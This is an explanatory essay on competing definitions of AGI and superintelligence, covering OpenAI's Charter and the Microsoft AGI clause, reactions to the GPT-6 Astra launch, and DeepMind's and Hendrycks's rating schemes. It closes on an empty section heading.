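# How AI developers define AGI and superintelligence, and the evidence for human-level reasoning

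## Where the terms came from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's and at least as good. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say they are building one or the other. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said a little more carefully, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

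The one-line definition of AGI can't settle whether they were right, because it doesn't specify which person's abilities are the standard, which abilities matter, or how a system would show that it has them.

### History of the term

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would each set off an arms race, since both would remove the limits on weapons production that come from relying on people, who tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. He used the term to mean systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or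 military operation, from managing a mine to planning a battle.

A few years later, Shane Legg independently came up with the same phrase. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001. The book came out in 2007. Its definition required some self-understanding, "autonomous self-control", and the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when its makers built it. Unlike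 the earlier definition, it did not mention factories or battles, or explicitly compare the system with people.

The researchers who adopted the name were unusual in their field, which mostly built programs for single purposes such as chess or medical diagnosis. Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that people in the 1990s considered anyone who talked about building real thinking machines "a nutcase". The group eventually had its own conference and journal. Legg took the idea into industry when he co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought.

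OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, commits the company to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI, roughly, as systems that do most paid work better than people. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes it more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no reference to work. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the company's mission statement over nine years of tax filings, but AGI is still at its centre. Other companies have been vaguer. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2024 that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Hanna and Bender (2025) quote him in *The Myth of AGI* as part of a broader complaint that definitions of AGI shift to suit the economic interests of whoever offers them. That is a good reason to ask for a definition before accepting a claim about AGI, but it doesn't mean every definition is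 meaningless.

"Superintelligence" now also has an unrelated official use. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still wrote "AI". The official term covers AI of any strength, presumably including spam filters, so its use in a US government document does not imply superhuman ability.

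### Generality and performance

Comparing AI with human intelligence requires two scales. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and performance is how well it does them.

Musser's example is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else. Making it a thousand times faster would bring it no closer to AGI. The first large language models had the reverse problem. A language model is a program that developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, and in the process it picks up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Early models already had much of the breadth AGI requires, since they would attempt a poem, a translation or a legal question. Their main shortcoming was that they did most of these tasks badly.

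Much of the argument over whether AGI has arrived comes from conflating two scales, breadth and level of performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. Someone who cares mainly about breadth can reasonably say that AI passed the threshold years ago, while someone who expects it to match the best humans at everything will say it hasn't yet.

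Neither scale has an obvious human level, either. Goertzel observes that no real intelligence is totally general, so breadth is always a matter of degree. Most AI systems are far above human level in some areas and below it in others, so any single figure for their performance is misleading.

### What a definition has to settle

The most basic decision is which tasks count. Many definitions cover only mental work, roughly what a person could do remotely through a computer, so a system could meet them without being able to fix a tap. Gubrud's definition falls somewhere in between, because his AI replaces the pilot's brain and uses the aeroplane as its body. Burnell and colleagues list ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They include control of a robotic body under one of the ten but leave touch and smell for later versions.

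It also matters whether a definition counts tasks, whole occupations or underlying faculties. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey is old by the standards of the field and its dates have aged badly, but a gap of 69 years is large for two questions that sound so alike.

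A definition also has to settle how many of the tasks a system must manage. "Most" is a much lower bar than "virtually all", and Sarma and colleagues point out that it is ambiguous unless the definition states the total. Burnell and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence. A system that reasons superbly but forgets everything overnight would fail their test, though it might comfortably pass a majority test.

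A definition also needs a comparison group: the typical adult, the trained professional, the best expert alive, or all of humanity working together, which can do things no individual can. The human baseline in a test is the measured performance of a stated group of people. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and suggest that a system scoring above the sample's median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the people in it. This understates the requirement, because a person who scores above the median on all ten is fairly unusual. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. Abilities tend to go together in people, so the true share is larger, but even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, it would be about one in eleven.

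Autonomy is harder to define because the word covers two things. One is carrying out a long assignment without help. An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor over many steps, and a definition might require an agent to finish the work without a person dividing it up and correcting it along the way. The other is choosing which goals to pursue. Sarma and colleagues note that a system might qualify as AGI on economic grounds and still lack this independent pursuit of goals, which is the part of autonomy that raises safety concerns. OpenAI's Charter requires systems to be "highly autonomous", while DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework, which treats AGI as matching the range of human mental abilities, describes autonomy on a separate scale.

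A definition also has to settle whether a system must keep learning. Developers typically train a model and then release it with its internal settings fixed. The model can still use information it is given, such as a worked example in a user's message, but it won't retain the lesson unless the surrounding software saves it. A new employee, by contrast, is usually much more useful after six months than on the first day. Burnell and colleagues think that robust systems should be able to learn and retain new skills over time. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further, defining AGI by whether a system learns new skills as efficiently as people do.

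Finally, a definition has to settle whether the ability only needs to exist or people must also be using it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that made it, when it reaches widely used products, and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. Nobody knows how long the delay would be. American factories took two to four decades to get sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

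Here is how five definitions answer these questions. The last three follow the wording of Sarma and colleagues.

| Definition | What counts | Compared with | Acts on its own? | Learns new things? | Ability or effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Industrial and military operations that need human intelligence | The human brain | Implied | Yes | Ability |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book, 2007 | Varied complex problems in varied contexts | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Ability |
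| High-level machine intelligence | Most human professions | A typical human | Not specified | Not specified | Ability |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all mental tasks | The best human professionals | Not specified | Yes | Ability |
| Transformative AI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Effect: a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution |

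Consciousness does not appear in the table and is not part of the main definitions of AGI. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that his systems did not have to be "conscious". Goertzel avoided the older label "strong AI" partly because philosophers, following John Searle, already used it for a thesis about whether machines really have minds. The "self-understanding" in the 2007 definition can be read more plainly as metacognition, which Burnell and colleagues include among their ten faculties. They mean a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control it, which can be tested by checking, for example, whether a system can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Their scheme concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. Showing that a system meets any of these definitions would not establish whether it feels anything.

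### Models and tests

Most of the evidence about AGI comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Researchers use them to compare systems. Many of the systems now tested are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

A high score is informative only if the system hasn't already seen the questions. Language models learn from so much text that their training data can easily include published questions or close variants of them, a problem known as contamination. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions stay private. Another problem is saturation, when the top systems all score so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release.

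A model's test score can also depend heavily on its harness, the software that controls which tools the model can use and what information it keeps between steps. The AGI Society cites two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

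Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the result reflects its searching rather than its memory. They argue that, at a minimum, the people who supply the human baseline should have the same tools as the system.

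## AGI as doing most paid work better than people

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Under this definition, a system qualifies by the work it can do, regardless of how it learns or reasons. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion in the company, also referred to AGI for several years, so declaring that AGI had arrived could have had large financial consequences.

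### The wording of the definition

The Charter sets no threshold for "highly autonomous". Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model older than Astra, to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but "I had to sit there babysitting it for three hours," he told Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The model would pass a test that checked only the finished playlists, but it presumably would not count as highly autonomous under the Charter, because a person had to supervise it throughout. A reasonable threshold might be that the system needs no more supervision than a competent employee. That is demanding, but it allows some supervision, since employees have managers too.

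Autonomy in OpenAI's Charter can't sensibly mean freedom from human control. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman describes human judgment, oversight and control as "absolutely critical to maintain, and to maintain forever". If AGI had to be free of all three, OpenAI could not build it and also maintain them.

The Charter's definition uses the plural "systems", so a thousand narrow programs could satisfy it if together they outperformed humans at most paid work. Each could be better than people at one kind of work and useless at everything else, and none would need the breadth that the "G" in AGI stands for. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI wants to build "one AGI, one system", so the company evidently intends a single system, though the definition doesn't require one.

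The Charter's word "outperform" means doing better than humans, so matching them is not enough. Fortune (2025), reporting on OpenAI's restructuring that October, paraphrased the definition as performing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as a human or better, which is noticeably easier to meet. A program that translated exactly as well as a professional, at a hundredth of the price, would meet the paraphrased standard for that task. It would meet the Charter's only if price counts as part of performance, as an employer would probably say it does. "Humans" should probably mean people who do the work for a living. The average adult has never drafted a contract, so drafting one better than they could would not be much of an achievement.

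The phrase "economically valuable work" has attracted the most criticism. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the phrase contains a value judgment. She said that what counts depends on wages, regulation, institutions and "what societies choose to reward", and that the phrase leaves out much care and ethical judgment. For example, it includes a nursery worker's childcare but not a parent's, though they may do much the same things. A change in wages could therefore make a system AGI, or stop it being AGI, without any change in the system. This is a serious flaw in a definition of intelligence, but it matters less to someone who mainly wants to know when AI will transform the economy.

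The phrase also covers physical work, which Fortune's paraphrase leaves out. Suppose physical tasks account for 40% of all pay and desk work for the other 60%. A system that works only through a computer would have to outperform people at tasks that account for more than 50 of those 60 percentage points, or about 83% of the pay for desk work. If only cognitive tasks counted, just over half of the pay for desk work would be enough.

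### A worked example of "most"

"Most" is the hardest word to define because work has no natural unit. In an economy with 100 kinds of task, for example, AI might beat people at 60 that account for only 20% of working hours and 35% of pay. These might be short specialist tasks that pay well by the hour, such as checking a tax return or reading a scan. AI would then outperform humans at most economically valuable work if we count kinds of task, but not if we count hours or pay.

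Small changes to the example can reverse some of these verdicts:

| Economy | AI's share of kinds of task | AI's share of hours | AI's share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 60%: yes | 20%: no | 35%: no |
| A statistician splits each of the other 40 kinds in two | 43%: no | 20%: no | 35%: no |
| AI also wins five kinds that fill 15% of hours and earn 20% of pay | 65%: yes | 35%: no | 55%: yes |
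| Competition from AI halves pay for the original 60 kinds | 60%: yes | 20%: no | 21%: no |

Counting kinds of task is the weakest method because rewriting the list of tasks is enough to change the answer, as the second row shows. Pay fits the words "economically valuable" best. If AI did well at highly paid work, it could pass on pay long before it passed on hours, as in the third row.

But measuring work by pay means that AI can move further from AGI with no change in its capabilities. This happens in the last row, where competition from AI has lowered the pay for the work it does best. A workable version of the definition would use pay figures from a fixed date before AI began to affect wages, and would say whether "work" means separate tasks or whole jobs. The Charter does neither, so two people who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about whether it meets the definition.

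### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 OpenAI gave its staff a more detailed scale. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) lists its five levels. Level 1 systems are conversational chatbots. Level 2 systems, which OpenAI called "Reasoners", can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Level 3 systems are agents that can take actions, Level 4 systems can help with invention, and Level 5 systems can do the work of an entire organisation.

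Goldman noticed that AGI is not on the scale. Altman seems to have seen this as an advantage. In a January 2025 interview with Bloomberg, summarised in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said, "You can find people that would call each of those AGI," and he hoped the levels would give people something more specific to discuss.

None of the levels corresponds to the Charter's definition, because the scale ranks kinds of ability and the Charter is about how much work a system can do well. An AI could help invent a drug, which is Level 4, and still be worse than people at most paid work. An AI that never invented anything could meet the Charter's definition at Level 3 if it was better than people at bookkeeping, paralegal work, programming and most other paid work.

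When OpenAI introduced the scale, its executives told staff that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Its leaders have since tended to describe progress in other ways. In March 2025 the company wrote that it no longer expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break, and that it saw the first AGI as a step in "a series of systems of increasing usefulness" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*). That October Altman set a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he preferred to define that goal rather than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

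OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims leading results in operating computers and in professional work, and contributions to long-standing open problems in mathematics. Under the 2024 descriptions, this would put Astra at Level 3 and at least partly at Level 4. Level 5 is a much larger claim. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that "it's a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, has done so.

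### The Microsoft contract

The definition of AGI mattered commercially to OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Goldman quotes OpenAI's later description of its structure, under which the board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI.

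Under those terms, OpenAI would have benefited from declaring AGI early, because it could then have withheld its newest technology from Microsoft and sold it on better terms elsewhere. Microsoft would have kept its access for longer if the declaration came late. Even without declaring AGI, OpenAI could use the possibility as leverage in any renegotiation, though it had reason to hold back because it relied on Microsoft's money.

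The arrangement also gave OpenAI a reason to keep the definition vague, because a precise public test would have limited its freedom to choose when to declare AGI. In August, Fortune (2025) described a debate inside OpenAI, first reported by Wired, over whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI. Meanwhile, Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause and had reportedly considered walking away from the deal.

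By then OpenAI and Microsoft had apparently agreed on a much stricter test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces it to a report in The Information, which drew on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to under a cap on their returns, about $100 billion.

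The $100 billion threshold makes sense as protection for Microsoft, because it removes most of the danger of an early declaration of AGI, but it has little to do with the Charter's definition. A program that only chose advertisements might earn that much without being able to do any other job. If several companies had equally good systems that outperformed people at nearly everything, they might undercut each other and each earn far less. Halperin thinks that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave their industry "kind of like Uber and Lyft", making money but less than Google or Apple.

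The process changed again in October 2025, as part of the restructuring that gave Microsoft a roughly 27% stake in OpenAI's new for-profit company. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030 (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service would also last only until AGI. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI, and it became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

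An early declaration was therefore still worth something to OpenAI, but Microsoft had much less to lose from one. As a large shareholder, Microsoft would also recover part of its loss, because any revenue OpenAI stopped sharing would make OpenAI more valuable. The panel addressed the most obvious conflict of interest, though The Decoder objected that nobody had said who would sit on it or what criteria it would use. Without an agreed test for "most economically valuable work", the panel would have faced all the problems in the toy economy, with billions of dollars at stake. In a podcast that February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called the idea of a company awarding itself an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

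The panel's role in the payments soon ended. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so they would no longer depend on when AGI arrived. The percentage would stay the same, but the total would be capped. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, read the terms the same way. The same month, Altman published new principles for OpenAI, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as putting more emphasis on the present and less on a future AGI than the 2018 Charter did.

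### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the clause disappeared. At the press briefing, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He suggested that people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

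A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman answered that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger attached and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). A year earlier, answering yes would have started a process with legal consequences. Siegler, a technology writer, thought Brockman was essentially using AGI as a marketing term. He found OpenAI's flippancy disappointing, and argued that the declaration undercut the real work behind Astra and would not help with the growing backlash against AI.

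Brockman, whose line about a new era has been widely quoted, was even less definite in a Stratechery interview recorded before the announcement. He said OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all." He thought the model that would "cross most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it.

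Altman had been less enthusiastic about the term just days earlier, when Alex Heath interviewed him for Sources' podcast episode *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. Information Age quotes him there calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He also thought that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance. On another podcast, which Windows Central covered, he said "we never defined that" about AGI. OpenAI had in fact defined it in 2018, but had never turned the definition into something that anyone could measure.

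Jensen Huang of NVIDIA posted on 6 September that "AGI has arrived," adding that Astra had trained on 100,000 NVIDIA chips. By Roytburg's count, this was the third time he had declared AGI. On a podcast in March, he had used the term for an AI that could create a billion-dollar company, which is closer to the $100 billion clause than to the Charter's definition. His September post didn't mention that test.

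Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, replied within hours. He wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes both men. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He did, since NVIDIA sells the chips that OpenAI trains on, but that doesn't make him wrong. The missing definition is the stronger complaint. Marcus wasn't dismissing the model itself. In a post that gleem shared on a physics forum in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that several reports suggested Astra was "a genuine advance".

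OpenAI has an incentive too, even without the Microsoft clause. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Investors valued the company at more than $852 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Whether Astra meets the Charter's definition

Several people who argued about Astra used standards other than the Charter's. Walsh was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but under the Charter those things would count against Astra only if employers paid for them. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, compare AI with a well-educated adult, and their ten tests include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. A system could fail that test and still do most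 paid work better than people.

Forrester, a research firm, errs in the other direction. It announced that AGI had arrived because Astra met the first of four stages that Forrester had set out in August 2025. But a system at that stage works "within a specific domain" and "under close supervision", so it is not highly autonomous.

OpenAI has a reasonable case that Astra can do some computer work autonomously. Earlier AI systems often needed a programmer to write a special connector for each piece of software, whereas Astra can operate browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs directly. In OpenAI's video, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Axios cautioned that it was still unclear how well Astra could handle advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was still working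 on how companies would oversee and track such agents. The video shows that Astra can do these tasks at least once, but an employer also needs to know how often it fails and how much checking it requires.

There is strong evidence that Astra outperforms people on some tasks. It scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It also comfortably beat the average human tester on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Some people earn a living from mathematics or computer security, but nobody does from solving ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. The organisation behind the puzzles said that it was "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI".

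OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra provided the least evidence for the "most" part of this definition. Specialised scores, however high, don't show the share of paid work at which a system beats people. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out that the launch materials also left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks, which would have been the most relevant result.

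Financial markets offer an indirect check. Halperin argues that if investors expected AI to raise economic growth sharply, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth they expected. These rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, which he attributes partly to technology companies' heavy spending on AI, but Astra added little to the rise. He also cites the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases. This is decent evidence that investors don't expect an enormous boom soon, but weaker evidence about Astra's abilities, since adoption can lag years behind ability.

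If physical work counts, as the Charter's wording implies, Astra very probably falls short. It works through a computer, so it would have to outperform people at an overwhelming share of desk work to make up for the physical work it can't do. If only cognitive work counts, the case for Astra is stronger, but the launch results don't show that it outperforms professionals at more than half of that work, measured by either hours or pay. Brockman's personal view may turn out to be right for desk work, but OpenAI has not shown that Astra meets the company's own definition.

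The Charter still commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Luria told Roytburg that before Astra, OpenAI had not had the leading model for about a year. If AGI was that near in September 2026, another developer had probably come within two years of it first. OpenAI could reply that no rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious enough, or that the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. But anyone at the company who believes AGI has arrived should be able to explain why the promise never took effect.

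## AGI as matching the range of human mental abilities

Many researchers define AGI by the mental abilities that people have, whether or not anyone pays for them. They would say that a system lacked a basic part of general intelligence if it did most paid work better than people but forgot every conversation overnight. Such a system might still count as AGI under OpenAI's Charter, so long as employers found ways to work around its poor memory.

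Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues report in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that Legg and Goertzel popularised "AGI" as the name for a machine that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. This description doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Legg also co-wrote a 2026 paper with Burnell and colleagues that describes a system with "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have" as a historic milestone. This second description is more demanding because it includes abilities that only some people have. A machine that couldn't compose a string quartet, for example, could fit the first description but not the second.

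Each of these two Google DeepMind papers presents a scheme for rating AI systems based on this idea. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published another such scheme in October 2025, between the two papers.

### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions and concluded that a series of levels would be more useful than a single threshold. Their scheme covers only mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A system qualifies once it has shown it can do the tasks, even if nobody uses it for them.

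| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | A calculator | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
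| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None in 2023 |

The word "skilled" makes the percentiles much harder to reach. Most adults know no Finnish, so a program could beat half of them at translating it by getting a few words right. To be Competent at this task, it would have to do at least as well as half of the people who can translate Finnish.

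Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI most closely matched Legg's description and several others. They matched OpenAI's definition to Virtuoso AGI, two levels higher. An OpenAI employee and a DeepMind employee could therefore both use "AGI" carefully and still disagree about whether a system as good as the median professional is AGI. A general system at Level 5 would be a superintelligence.

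Like OpenAI's Charter, the scheme leaves "most" undefined. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks", which could mean 51% of them. Later in the paper, Morris and colleagues write that the share should be very high, though probably below 100%, and decline to give a number. They also propose no test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing AGI definitions, adds that nobody has set a procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. Those choices remain tied to Google DeepMind, which also builds the systems it would be rating.

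Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to dividing systems into narrow and general, arguing that generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property". They propose a scale from G.0, for a system that can do nothing, to G.5, for one that can do every human mental task. They rate AlphaGo G.1 because it has mastered one game, a Waymo driverless car G.2 because driving combines several related tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5 G.3 because it can work in quite different fields. Morris and colleagues would call both AlphaGo and a fully self-driving car narrow.

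The objection is right about the two columns, but a little unfair to the paper as a whole. Morris and colleagues already treat generality as a matter of degree, defining it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. The two columns are confusing, though, because the language models of 2023 appear in both, as Emerging AGI overall and as Competent narrow AI for short essays and simple programming. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) mentions only the narrow rating and concludes that Morris and colleagues had denied the models any level of AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is less confusing but still coarse, giving ChatGPT-3.5 the same G.3 rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later Anthropic model that could also operate a web browser.

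Morris and colleagues put autonomy on its own scale, which describes how people use a system. At Level 0 people do everything themselves. At Levels 1 through 5 the AI is a tool, a consultant that people call on when they want it, a collaborator on equal terms, an expert that leads the work while people guide it, and an agent that works fully on its own. ("Expert" is also the name of Level 3 on the performance scale.) More capable systems make the higher levels practical, but people can still choose lower ones. A hospital might use a Virtuoso AGI as a consultant and leave every decision to its doctors, and the system would still be AGI under this scheme.

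### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the basis of most major IQ tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving large numbers of people many different mental tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. For example, if people who are good at one memory test are usually good at another, both tests probably draw on the same underlying ability.

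Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains worth ten points each. They define AGI as a system that scores all 100 points. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
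| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding a number to it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
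| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The models scored zero for memory storage because they cannot retain new information after training. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and call it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. In memory retrieval, both models scored zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

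Speed is one of GPT-5's weakest domains, even though computers are fast, because the tests include reacting to sounds and images. The domain has ten tests worth one point each, including one that involves drawing circles with a mouse for 20 seconds. Planning is also worth one point, although it almost certainly matters more to general intelligence than drawing circles quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

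The 100-point standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" implies. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents someone who has mastered everything tested, rather than someone with a degree. Their sample questions ask for the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and plenty of graduates would miss at least one. A typical graduate would presumably score below 100, though how far below is unclear. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people.

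In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for any 2026 model. Anyone can grade a newer system by hand, because the definition describes kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, but different graders may well reach different totals.

Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, interpreted the results optimistically. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) wrote that AI was already halfway to AGI and that the rest would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Khoja gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When AI Frontiers cross-posted the essay, he added that the latest models had made him more confident.

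Calling GPT-5 "halfway" to AGI is accurate as a count of points but could mislead about the remaining work. GPT-5 scored 57 points to GPT-4's 27, but none of that gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. These three domains account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, so more than half of the remaining gap was in areas where scores had not improved in two years. A breakthrough in memory could change this quickly, but the rise from 27 to 57 is poor evidence that one is coming.

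### Averages and minimum standards

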